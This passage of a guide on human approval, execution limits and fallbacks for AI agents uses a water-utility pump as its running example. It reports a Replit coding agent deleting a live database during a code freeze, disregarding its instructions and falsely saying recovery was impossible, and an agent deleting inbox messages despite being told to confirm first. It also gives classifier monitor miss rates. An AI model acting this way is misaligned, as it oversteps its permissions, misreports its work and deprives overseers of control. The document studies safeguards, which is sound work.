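The *two-person rule* requires two authorised people to agree to the same action. Saltzer and Schroeder listed this among their design principles as "separation of privilege", and mentioned safe-deposit boxes that need two keys and weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command. It differs from separation of duties, in which the two people do different jobs. The gateway would have to check that the two approvals have the same fingerprint and come from different people, not from one person with two accounts.

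If two reviewers each independently miss a share *m* of bad proposals, a share *m*² gets past both, so a 20% miss rate falls to 4%. Reviewers are rarely that independent. A drifting level sensor would mislead both, and a reviewer who sees that a trusted colleague has approved is likely to look less closely. Hiding the first decision until the second reviewer has decided takes little effort and removes the second problem.

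### Article 14 of the AI Act

European law requires a second person in one narrow case. The European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the AI Act's text as amended to 27 July 2026, begins with a general requirement that providers design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely.

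None of this requires approval before every action. Annex III of the Act lists safety components in the supply of water as high-risk, so it could cover some pump controls. A utility might satisfy the article with an approval step or, if the risk were low enough, with an automatic pump that has a stop button and a trained operator watching it.

Article 14(5) sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, for example when a camera system matches faces in a crowd against a watchlist. The organisation using the system may not take any action or decision based on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The article requires natural persons, so a classifier can't be one of the two.

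The rule doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. This is a large exception, because these fields include many of the most likely users. Under Recital 73, an explanatory passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people can also come from the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. The rule therefore requires two judgements without fully separating duties.

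These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them from August 2026. The duties for uses in Annex III, including remote biometric identification, now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products under EU safety legislation from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review reported both dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

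Regulators also have to decide how to check compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the utility's screen has a "reject" button, but it would take a trial to find out whether operators press it when the proposal is wrong.

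### The deleted Replit database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*).

Lemkin said he had told the agent not to change any code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025). In screenshots that SFist (2025) described, the agent's messages admitted to disregarding an instruction to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". (A language model's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence about the cause.)

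Lemkin had only put instructions in a prompt. There was no gate, because no enforcement point held the agent's commands until he had decided. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a similar case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting" and it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to the database deletion by announcing an automatic separation between development and live databases, which doesn't depend on the agent following an instruction.

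A gate is ignored when the software holds a command for approval and a person clicks "approve" without reading it. If Replit had held the deletion, and Lemkin had approved it unread because it was the fortieth prompt that evening, he would still have lost the database.

After an incident, the utility can usually tell the two failures apart from the log. If the pump changed speed without an approval record, the utility has to fix the gateway or the credentials, and more training for operators won't help. If there is a valid approval record for a bad proposal, the gateway worked and the utility has to look at how people decide. It can also test for a missing gate in advance, as Biometric Update recommends, by giving the agent a genuine user and an urgent deadline, letting it try the action directly, and checking that the receiving system refuses.

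### How often people say yes

The largest published figures on approval come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which by default asked users before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most of the requests are probably harmless. Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, so they do push back on some kinds of request. Many also turned off permission prompts themselves, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that bypasses them.

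To measure attention, Anthropic had a research vendor test 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The obvious explanation is *approval fatigue*, the loss of attention after many requests, but testers who clicked through prompts fastest may also have been the most likely to reach the fiftieth. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells the automatic alternative.

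At a catch rate of 13.6%, even two fully independent reviewers would together catch only about 25% of the dangerous commands, so the two-person rule wouldn't make approval an effective safeguard.

Yan studied 113 people without software backgrounds, who supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of these out-of-scope actions. Another group first wrote standing rules ("allow", "ask" or "never") for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and approved 67% of the out-of-scope actions that reached them. This group saw about 11 prompts each instead of 18, so fewer prompts did not make people stricter.

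Some of those approvals were probably sincere. Among participants who decided on everything, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which few people would mind. The 67% also excludes participants whose rule was "never", since they saw no prompt to refuse.

Uninformative prompts make the problem worse. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files, and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had switched on automatic approval for everything, often to avoid the prompts. In 31, the prompt didn't explain the effect on the files. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. The reports don't include cases where approval prevented trouble, so they can't be used to measure how often approval works.

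A long run of approvals is also poor evidence that people trust an agent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may instead reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. If the operator has approved 50 proposals in a row, the utility shouldn't conclude that she thinks the agent needs no approval.

### Automatic approval by a classifier

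Anthropic's alternative gives most of these decisions to a *classifier*, a second AI model that allows or blocks actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, fixed rules first allow harmless actions such as reading files, and edits inside the project also skip the classifier. The classifier checks the rest, including most commands.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results that tools return. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier, and hostile text in a web page doesn't reach it. A fast first stage flags suspicious actions, and a slower second stage reasons about them. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

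Anthropic published error rates for both stages, on a version of the classifier that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, of 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, of 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data thefts missed, of 1,000 synthetic attempts | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the system bearable to use but lets more dangerous actions through. In the 52 real cases, the agent had taken more initiative than its user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to the code) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

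The gateway at the water utility compares two fingerprints, so it can't accept approval of 40 minutes as approval of 50. A classifier has to infer from a conversation what the user meant to permit, so it sometimes makes the familiar error of treating an approval as broader than it was.

In the experiment with paid testers, the classifier blocked 89.0% of the dangerous commands, while the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so having them review the commands it allowed would have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

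Evidence from real sessions supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the sessions, and because users chose their own mode, the two groups may have differed in other ways. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, also attacked the classifier with synthetic cases. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.

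Anthropic began making auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. By November it was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. So far, auto mode has been compared with tired users clicking through prompts, and a careful reviewer with time to think might do much better than either.

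An institution that automates approval gives a service the right to approve. The log should therefore name the classifier and its version as the approver. If the entry contains only "approved", an auditor may later assume that a person gave the approval.

### Keeping approval from becoming a formality

Critics of approval steps can reasonably argue that a person who accepts everything adds delay and a false sense of safety and, worse, gives the organisation someone to blame when something goes wrong. The evidence above supports this for frequent, routine prompts. It is less relevant to approval of a few important decisions, and several remedies are meant to shift approval towards those.

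The simplest option is to ask less often. The utility could handle changes of up to five percentage points by rule and send the operator only larger ones. Yan's results suggest that fewer requests alone won't make the operator more careful, so the remaining requests have to look different from the old ones. Reusing earlier decisions also avoids some requests. Bindschaedler and colleagues allow this only if the new situation matches the old one in every respect the rules define as relevant, and they write a new record each time. At a reservoir where the level and the forecast keep changing, exact matches would be rare.

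Batching puts several actions into one decision. The agent might propose eight speed changes for the night as a single schedule, with the total volume of water and the expected peak level. The operator could notice that the changes, though each acceptable alone, would together cause an overflow, which she might miss if they arrived one at a time. Claude Code's users rejected plans far more often than single commands, which fits this idea, although a plan also contains more to disagree with. Each change in the batch still needs its own fingerprint and can run only once. If the operator rejects one, the agent should recalculate the others.

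Better displays have the most direct experimental support. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, examined requests that look harmless in isolation. In their example, a user wants an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called `report.csv`. The recipient and file name are fine, but the agent built the file from the raw invoices.

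The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four displays. Each person judged six forbidden and six legitimate requests.

| Display | Forbidden requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

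Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. The last display added a plain statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence. After adjustment, it did 7.9 points better than the full log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse, so the difference may not be real. The two displays performed about the same on violations that depended on several earlier steps. Half of the requests in the study were forbidden, which probably kept people alert, whereas an operator who sees one bad proposal a month may stop reading the screen, however good it is.

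Hossain and colleagues would let software block what it can recognise and send people the cases where evidence is missing. For the pump, the gateway can reject 95% without asking anybody. The operator's time is better spent reviewing a proposal that relies on a sensor nobody has checked since Tuesday.

Approval can also fail because an agent that controls the operator's browser may be able to click "approve" itself. Biometric Update suggests that a signed-in session may be enough for routine requests, while riskier ones should require something the agent can't produce. This could be a *passkey*, a login credential that the operator unlocks on her own device, or a biometric check that confirms a live person is present. Either check shows who approved but not whether she read the proposal, and if she has to touch a sensor 60 times a shift, that will become a habit too.

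Some bad proposals will get through, and reversible execution allows their effects to be undone. In the Replit case, The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that covered database changes, although the agent had claimed that recovery was impossible. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that permission prompts show whether an action can be undone, so that users don't treat every action of the same type as equally risky.

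If an approval screen calls an action "reversible", it should say precisely what that means. Replit's rollback returned the whole project to an earlier checkpoint, so it would also discard any good work done since. The operator can return the pump to 60% within seconds, but that won't recover water that has spilled over the reservoir's edge. The prompt could give a time limit, such as "can be undone without overflow until 18:20", if the utility trusts the level estimate behind it.

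## The right to execute on a physical asset

A command that moves equipment depends on an estimate of the equipment's state, and the estimate may be wrong. A program can check whether a file exists before deleting it, but the software that runs the water utility's pump can only estimate the water level from a sensor and a model. Time may also be short, because the pump keeps moving water while people discuss whether to stop it. Some effects, such as a flood, can't be undone.

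An execute right over a physical asset therefore needs tight bounds, and the asset needs equipment that can overrule whoever holds the right.

### From the model to the motor

Suppose the operator has approved the AI agent's proposal to run the pump at 75% for 40 minutes. The command then passes through three more stages:

1. The gateway compares the command with the approval record and with the pump's *operating limits*, the bounds within which an execute right holds.
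2. The controller beside the pump receives the setting and adjusts the motor's power many times a second to hold the speed. It also has built-in limits, and stops the motor if the bearings overheat, for example.
3. An *independent safety system* cuts the motor's power if it detects danger, whatever command the gateway or the controller has sent. At this reservoir, a float switch 4.7 m above the floor does the job. The wall is 5.0 m high.

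Operating limits can cover value, rate, place, time and total. All the figures below are invented, including the 80% and 60 minutes from the utility's policy table.

| Limit | For this pump | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Value | At most 80% of full speed | Strain on the motor and pipes |
| Rate | At most 5 percentage points a minute | Surges of pressure |
| Place | This pump only | Commands to the pump that serves the hospital |
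| Time | At most 60 minutes for each command | A pump that runs all night because nobody stopped it |
| Total | At most 3 hours above 60% in any 12 hours | A string of short commands that amounts to one long one |

The float switch needs its own wiring to the motor's power supply, and it must not share a sensor, software or network with the other stages. If it took its reading from the sensor that feeds the model, a single fault in that sensor would defeat both the switch and the model. Larger plants use a *safety instrumented system*, which has its own sensors, logic, and valves or circuit breakers. The agent may have a right to view the switch's status but should have no means of resetting or disabling the switch.

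### Where AI belongs in a control system

In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC, the cyber security agencies of the United States and Australia, published guidance with seven partner agencies on AI in *operational technology* (OT), the devices and computers that monitor or control physical equipment. The guidance groups uses of AI by their level in the *Purdue model*, a common way to divide an industrial network into levels, from the equipment at the bottom to the business offices at the top.

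| Level | Uses of AI in the guidance | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | A source of data for training models and spotting deviations | Level sensor and pump motor |
| 1: local controllers | Small, pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or maintain a known safe state | The pump's controller |
| 2: local supervision | Models that detect early signs of a fault and alert operators | The operator's control screen |
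| 3: site-wide supervision | Predictions of maintenance needs, and recommendations to operators | The demand forecast and recommended speed |
| 4 and 5: business networks | AI agents and large language models (LLMs) that improve business processes or analyse OT data | The planning analyst's tools |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3 and LLMs at levels 4 and 5, possibly on data exported from the control network. An LLM-based agent that sent settings to the pump would therefore reach from the top levels almost to the bottom.

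The agencies are firmest about physical safety. They write that LLMs and similar AI "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions about such equipment, because they may be too unreliable and can produce plausible but false information. At the utility, an LLM could recommend 75%, but it should not decide whether 4.7 m is a safe height for the float switch or whether somebody may disconnect the switch for an afternoon. This doesn't rule out all AI in control, since the agencies' own table includes small models inside level 1 controllers.

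For control more generally, the agencies advise limiting how far AI actively controls equipment without a human in the loop, both for safety and because AI may respond too slowly for the process. If the AI only makes recommendations, staff can handle them through the organisation's existing change procedure. If it influences control directly, problems can grow before operators notice them, so the agencies recommend points at which a person has to step in. These could be triggered by a safety threshold or a reading from a different sensor. For example, the utility might return control to the operator whenever the reading from a second level sensor passes 4.2 m.

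A human in the loop can't help with adjustments that the motor needs several times a second. The controller makes those, and its program is simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. The choice between 60% and 75% can wait a few minutes, which leaves time for the kind of approval described in the previous section.

The later parts of the guidance cover day-to-day operation. Owners should list every AI component and everything that depends on it, and log the AI's inputs and outputs under an identity clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. They should set safe operating bounds for each device, which also help reveal when a model has become less accurate since its training. Staff should practise checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound of the machine, because people who rely on AI for years may lose the skill to run the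 equipment without it. Supplier contracts should let the operator switch off AI features.

All of this advice is voluntary, and the agencies acknowledge gaps it can't fill: international AI standards mostly concern office computing, and AI systems may not meet the safety standards that critical infrastructure requires. The agencies give reasons for their judgement about LLMs but no test results.

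### One-way data links

A control network can share data without letting outsiders send it commands. OT Security Notes (2026), lecture notes from LMU Munich, describe the *data diode*, a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A typical design uses an optical fibre with a light source at the control network's end and only a light detector at the other. An intruder who takes over every computer on the outside still can't send a command through the fibre, because the outside end has no light source.

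A diode therefore allows viewing and use but provides no path for execution. The utility could place its forecasting model and the agent outside, feed them readings through the diode, and show the recommended speed on a separate screen in the control room. The operator would then decide whether to enter it in the control system.

The design has drawbacks. The outside computer can't confirm that a reading arrived or request a missing one, though the sender can number its readings and send each one twice, so that the receiver can at least detect a gap. An engineer at home who sees the level pass 4.5 m can't stop the pump through the diode either, and has to telephone somebody. The diode also protects only its own cable. A forgotten modem in the pump house, or a laptop that a contractor connects to both networks, would provide another route in.

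Suppliers sometimes describe a weaker arrangement in similar terms. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) produced with partner agencies, recommends that every connection begin inside the control network, so that the network needs no ports open to incoming connections. An outside supplier that needs access connects to an intermediary in a separate zone, which relays and monitors the traffic. Ideally, the link is active only while somebody needs it.

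But an ordinary connection carries data both ways once it is open. If the pump's controller regularly contacts an outside server to fetch its next setting, the server controls the pump even though the connection is outbound. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend "push-based" designs, in which the control network sends data out without giving the AI persistent access, and one-way transfer where data must reach business networks. A buyer who hears that "data only flows out" should ask whether hardware or a firewall rule enforces this, and what the controller does with any reply.

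If the utility later wants the agent to execute changes itself, it will need a return path, which can be tightly restricted. An intruder could do far less through a gateway that accepts only a speed and a duration for one pump than through a remote login to the control system.

### Checking a command against an uncertain state

A command that arrives through the proper channel may still rest on a false picture of the world. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews research on this problem in robots, vehicles and other machines. Or defines a *silent failure* as one in which the system authorises an action that the true state would not allow, or that the available evidence is too weak to support, yet keeps running and reports no error. By this definition, a robot that drives blindly through an empty corridor has failed, even though it hits nothing. Or heads STATE16, a company in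 this business, so he has a commercial interest in concluding that machines need an independent check before they act.

The check that Or sets out tests a command against every plausible state, not just the most likely one. Let *a* be the proposed action and *U*<sub>t</sub> the set of states that the equipment could plausibly be in at time *t*. Write each constraint as a function *c*<sub>k</sub>(*a*, *s*) that is zero or negative when action *a* satisfies it in state *s*. The system authorises the action only if

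max<sub>*s* ∈ *U*<sub>t</sub></sub> max<sub>*k*</sub> *c*<sub>k</sub>(*a*, *s*) ≤ 0.

The command must satisfy every constraint in every plausible state. If it fails this test, the system can modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer the decision to a person. The model's confidence in its command is not part of the test, because a model can be confident even when its estimate of the state is wrong.

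#### The warehouse robot

Or's example is a robot in a warehouse aisle that has to reach a pallet. It proposes to travel at *v* = 1.2 m/s. Its sensors and software need τ = 0.25 s to react, its brakes slow it by *b* = 1.6 m/s², and the operator of the warehouse wants a margin *m* of 0.2 m. The distance it needs for stopping is

*d* = *v*τ + *v*²/(2*b*) + *m* = 0.30 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 0.95 m.

An obstruction blocks part of the robot's view, so it can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. The robot needs 0.95 m to stop, so the system should refuse the command. Alternatively, the system could lower the commanded speed to 1.0 m/s, which would reduce the stopping distance to about 0.76 m, within the clear 0.8 m.

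Other safeguards could easily miss this. A filter for harmful instructions would allow "move to the target pallet", and a controller using an outdated map would also accept the speed. Only a check on the quality of the robot's information would reveal the problem.

#### The pump

At the reservoir, suppose the level rises by 0.03 m a minute while the pump runs at 75%. The upper limit is 4.5 m, so for a starting level *s* and a run of *n* minutes, the constraint is

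*c*(*n*, *s*) = *s* + 0.03*n* − 4.5 ≤ 0.

The lower limit of 2.0 m doesn't matter here, because the level starts well above it and only rises. The most likely starting level is 3.1 m, and a run of 40 minutes adds 1.2 m. Whether the command passes depends on how far the estimate could be wrong:

| Estimate | Highest plausible start | Highest level after 40 minutes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 ± 0.2 m | 3.3 m | 4.5 m | Passes, with nothing to spare |
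| 3.1 ± 0.3 m | 3.4 m | 4.6 m | Blocked, or cut to 36 minutes |
| 3.1 ± 0.4 m | 3.5 m | 4.7 m | Blocked, or cut to 33 minutes |

The estimate is 3.1 m in every row, so a check that used only the estimate would calculate a final level of 4.3 m and pass all three. With a better sensor, the utility could safely pump for longer.

If the gateway cuts the run to 33 minutes, the action no longer matches the 40 minutes the operator approved. The utility should therefore do the check before the proposal reaches her, so she sees and approves the shorter run. The gateway should repeat the check just before execution and refuse the command if the estimate has become less certain since the first check.

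The rate is also an estimate. If demand is lower than forecast and the level rises by 0.035 m a minute, even the run that passed would end at 4.7 m. An error of half a centimetre a minute in the rate matters as much here as an extra 0.2 m of uncertainty about the starting level, so the set of plausible states has to cover both.

The utility also has to choose how wide to make the range. The operator's screen shows a 90% interval of 2.8 to 3.4 m, so if the errors are symmetrical, the true level will be above 3.4 m about one time in 20. That may be acceptable for a display, but it is a poor basis for a command that could cause a flood. A very wide range, however, would block nearly every command. Suppose one command in 1,000 is unsafe, and the check catches every unsafe command but also blocks 2% of the safe ones. It will then block about 21 commands in every 1,000, 20 of them by mistake, and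 operators would soon look for a way around the check.

Because a correct refusal can also come too late, Or proposes measuring both the share of invalid actions a system intervenes on and the share it intervenes on before they take effect. A system that flagged 95 of 100 invalid commands, but flagged 15 of those 95 only after they had taken effect, would score 95% on the first measure and 80% on the second. Or's paper is a review and doesn't test a system against these measures.

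The check fails if the true value lies outside the plausible range. If the sensor has drifted and the real level is 4.4 m, the water will reach 4.5 m in just over three minutes. The gateway will still have authorised a run of at least 33 minutes, because no row of the table covered such a large error, leaving the utility dependent on the float switch.

### The Taum Sauk reservoir

In 2005 a real reservoir failed in roughly this way, without any AI. The Taum Sauk power station in Missouri generated electricity by releasing water it had pumped up to a mountaintop reservoir. Before dawn on 14 December, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Water poured over the wall, the rock dam beneath gave way, and about 5.4 million cubic metres escaped in some 25 minutes, according to *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), an investigation for the US energy regulator. The flood knocked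 a house off its foundation and injured three children, according to ENR's *Independent Panel Named to Investigate Missouri Reservoir Failure*.

The plant had two separate systems to prevent overfilling. One stopped the pumps when the measured water level reached a set height, and the other was an emergency backup. Both dated from November 2004, when the owner, AmerenUE, lined the reservoir to stop leaks. The company did not anchor the level sensors' pipe to the concrete, because doing so would have pierced the new liner. The pipe shifted, and the sensors began to read too low. Staff noticed in October 2005 and lowered the automatic stop from 1,596 to 1,594 feet above sea level. The lowest part of the wall stood at 1,596.99 feet, so the new setting allowed for an error of about 3 feet (0.9 m). About ten weeks later, the pumps overfilled the reservoir. Rogers and Watkins, of Missouri University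 of Science and Technology, also list badly programmed sensors among the causes.

The backup was a set of probes that would shut the plant down if water touched them. Employees had raised the probes so high that the water never reached them, according to police findings reported in St. Louis Public Radio's *Ameren moved sensors on Taum Sauk reservoir* (2007).

The backup was supposed to be independent of the main system, but the company's own employees could disable it by moving it. The right to adjust a safety device is as powerful as the right to run the pump, so the utility should give the two rights to different people and require a second person's approval for each change to the device. Lifting the float by hand and seeing the motor stop confirms that the switch works, but not that it hangs at the right height. An engineer also has to measure its height against the lowest point of the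 wall, and repeat the measurement over the years. The wall at Taum Sauk originally reached 1,599 feet, but the rock beneath it had settled by one to two feet.

Some protection needs no sensor. Taum Sauk had no spillway to carry away excess water, and it routinely stored water 6 to 8 feet up a 10-foot wall. Cabin Creek, a similar reservoir in Colorado, keeps its water at least 6 feet below the top of the rock. Hendron and colleagues note that pumps once overfilled Cabin Creek too, and that the dam held.

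### A digital twin for an electricity control room

In *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026) built and tested an assistant for the control rooms that run high-voltage electricity grids, where operators have to search several screens under time pressure. An operator types a question in ordinary language, and an LLM chooses which analysis to run on a digital twin of the Greek transmission network.

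The system has four layers. The operator works in a dashboard, and the LLM receives her question. A *governance layer* checks everything the LLM asks for. The twin sits behind this layer and contains the measurements, the model of the network and the programs that calculate power flows. The LLM can't reach the twin directly. It can only produce a structured tool request or a final answer, and the governance layer treats both as data, never as code to run.

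| The language model may | The governance layer prevents it from |
|---|---|
| Choose among nine listed tools and fill in their arguments | Using any other tool, or arguments in the wrong form |
| Make up to five tool requests for each question | Continuing past that limit |
| Propose a simulated line failure or a new forecast | Running either without the operator's approval |
| Comment on the results | Supplying the numbers in its answer |

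In the last row, the twin returns each result as a value, a unit and a time, with a label such as F1. The LLM writes only the label, and the governance layer inserts the value. If the LLM writes a figure of its own, the layer withholds the answer and shows a standard summary of the results instead. If more than half of the expected measurements are missing, the operator gets a notice about the gap instead of an answer.

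Approval follows the principles of the previous section. Each approval works once, expires after five minutes by default, and covers one tool with one set of arguments for one user and session. But of the three tools that require approval, one simulates a line failure and two make forecasts. None of them opens a switch or changes a generator's output, so the operator approves only uses of the twin, and the system does not execute actions on the grid.

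The researchers wrote 118 tasks, including 14 attacks, and ran each five times. After every run, they checked the system's log against four rules: only listed tools ran, no run exceeded its request limit, nothing that required approval ran without it, and every number came from the twin. The system broke none of these rules in 590 runs. It chose the right tool in 96.5% of routine runs and completed 93.7% of all runs successfully. In a further study with four LLMs, the rules held in all 1,416 runs, although the success rate varied from 89.8% to 94.1% by model.

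The comparisons help to explain which part did what:

| Arrangement | Routine tasks completed | Approval rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| LLM with governance layer | 92.5% | 0 of 45 runs |
| Same LLM without the layer | 47.3% | 45 of 45 runs |
| Fixed rules instead of the LLM, with the layer | 77.4% | 0 of 45 runs |

The 45 violations are unsurprising, because the tasks called for those simulations and forecasts and nothing was in place to block them. The drop in completed tasks is more informative. Without the layer, the LLM chose the right tool almost as often, but most of its failures contained quantities that the data didn't support. The layer's checks took only 12 to 16 milliseconds per request, compared with nearly two seconds for the LLM itself.

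The remaining errors concern meaning. When asked about wind power, the LLM sometimes retrieved the figures for solar power. The figures were genuine and correctly labelled, so the LLM broke no rule, but an operator in a hurry could have mistaken them for wind figures. In three runs, the LLM proposed simulating the failure of one line when the task specified two. The approval step handled these proposals correctly, because it compares the execution with the proposal, not with what the operator originally wanted.

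Test software gave the approvals in place of a human operator, so the study doesn't show whether a person would have caught the mistakes. The researchers plan to test that next. The twin also calculates only settled conditions, so it can't represent the first seconds after a fault, when a wrong action could do the most damage. It is a small model of one network with 46 lines. The study is good evidence that ordinary software can hold an LLM to fixed rules, but it doesn't show that an LLM could safely operate the grid.

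### Fallback and the danger of stopping

When a check blocks a command or a system fails, the equipment still has to do something. The *fallback* is whatever it does then. Stopping seems the obvious choice, but van Schalkwyk and Whiteley, in *Digital Twin Consortium Framework for Trustworthy AI Agent Deployment*, a 2026 manifesto for industrial AI, warn that an abrupt halt can leave a physical system in an undefined or unsafe state. They want agents to give way in steps to simpler kinds of control. (Van Schalkwyk works for XMPro, a vendor, and the views are the authors' own.)

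Stopping a physical asset can itself cause harm. If a pump stops suddenly, the water moving through a long pipe can cause a pressure surge that bursts the pipe. If the pump stays off, the reservoir drains and the hospital it supplies loses its water. An agent that halts halfway through a sequence may have opened one valve without closing another. Cutting the motors of a drone in flight is about the worst response available.

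The utility therefore needs a different fallback for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Fallback | What the fallback depends on |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stops responding | The controller finishes the approved run and returns to 60% | A timer inside the controller |
| The gateway loses contact with head office | Simple automatic control: the pump starts at 2.5 m and stops at 4.2 m | A working level sensor |
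| Two level sensors disagree | The operator runs the pump by hand | A trained person on site, and another way to read the level |
| Water reaches the float switch | The motor loses power at once | Pipes that can withstand a sudden stop |

The timer matters because the connection could break. If the agent sent "75%" now and planned to send "60%" in 40 minutes, losing the connection in between would leave the pump at 75%. A single command that includes the duration and the return to 60% avoids this problem.

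The fallbacks in the right-hand column are easy to neglect. Or points out that no fallback is automatically safe, since a safe stop, a backup controller and a call to a human each work only under certain conditions. A simple backup controller would be useless after a sensor fault if it relied on the same sensor. Calling the operator doesn't help if the reservoir will overflow in three minutes and she is twenty minutes away.

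CISA and ASD's ACSC advise owners to set performance and safety thresholds at which a system returns to conventional control, and to plan in advance how to bypass or replace the AI. NCSC asks whether operations can continue by hand when a connection fails, and whether staff have a clear and tested procedure. The utility could test its procedure by running the pump manually for one shift a month. This would reduce efficiency somewhat, but without it staff might have to run the pump manually for the first time in two years during an emergency.

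An abrupt stop is sometimes still the best option. If the water is 0.3 m from the top of the wall, a damaged pipe is probably better than a flooded street. The utility should compare the two when it installs the float switch, because there will be no time to do so in an emergency.

### Harm within the limits

The pump could injure someone even when a command stays within every limit. If the contractor has his hands inside the casing when the agent sends a setting of 70% for ten minutes, the command passes every check, because none of the checks covers whether someone is working on the pump. The utility could add a rule that blocks the pump during open maintenance jobs, but the rule would work only if somebody had recorded the job. Industrial sites often use a padlock for this reason. The contractor locks the pump's power switch off and keeps the key, so no command can start the motor.

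If a chemical spill has reached the river, pumping at a normal speed fills the reservoir with contaminated water. Limits on speed, time and level would still allow this because they don't depend on water quality.

Commands that are harmless individually can also cause damage in combination. Two pumps that each stay below 80% may draw so much water from a shared main that the pressure drops for a whole district. An agent that alternates between 60% and 80% all evening may stay within the limit on rate and still wear out the motor. The utility can also limit the total flow from the main and the number of changes a day, but people usually think of such limits only after the first breakdown.

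Limits on execution also cannot catch an agent's failure to act. If firefighters are drawing water and the agent proposes nothing, the gateway receives no command to check. Only a low-water alarm independent of the agent would alert the operator.

Some systems try to judge commands in context. RoboGuard, which Or's review includes, applies safety rules that take account of a robot's surroundings. In its developers' experiments, it reduced the share of unsafe plans that were executed from 92% to below 2.5%. Such a check might detect the contractor or the spill if it had the relevant information. It can also make mistakes that a fixed limit can't, so the utility would do better to add it in front of the limits and the float switch than to replace either.

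## Passing rights on to agents and services

The water utility's maintenance manager needs new seals for a pump and asks an AI agent to buy them. The agent hands the ordering to a *sub-agent*, a second AI agent that does one part of the task, and the sub-agent instructs a payment service. When the money leaves the utility's account, two agents and a service have acted on the manager's authority, but she has dealt only with the first agent.

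*Delegation* is when one principal passes part of its rights to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes it from splitting up a task, because delegation also assigns responsibility and makes somebody accountable for the outcome. The utility must therefore decide both who may place an order and who is accountable if the order is wrong.

### The intersection rule

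At any step in the chain, a principal may do at most what the user may do herself, what the organisation running the agent permits, and what every grant so far has passed on. Let *U* be the user's own rights, *P* the organisation's policy for agents, and *G*<sub>i</sub> the rights that grant *i* passes on. After *k* grants, the remaining rights are at most

*R*<sub>k</sub> = *U* ∩ *P* ∩ *G*<sub>1</sub> ∩ … ∩ *G*<sub>k</sub>.

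For the seals, the invented limits might be these:

| Source of the limit | Suppliers | Goods | Most per payment |
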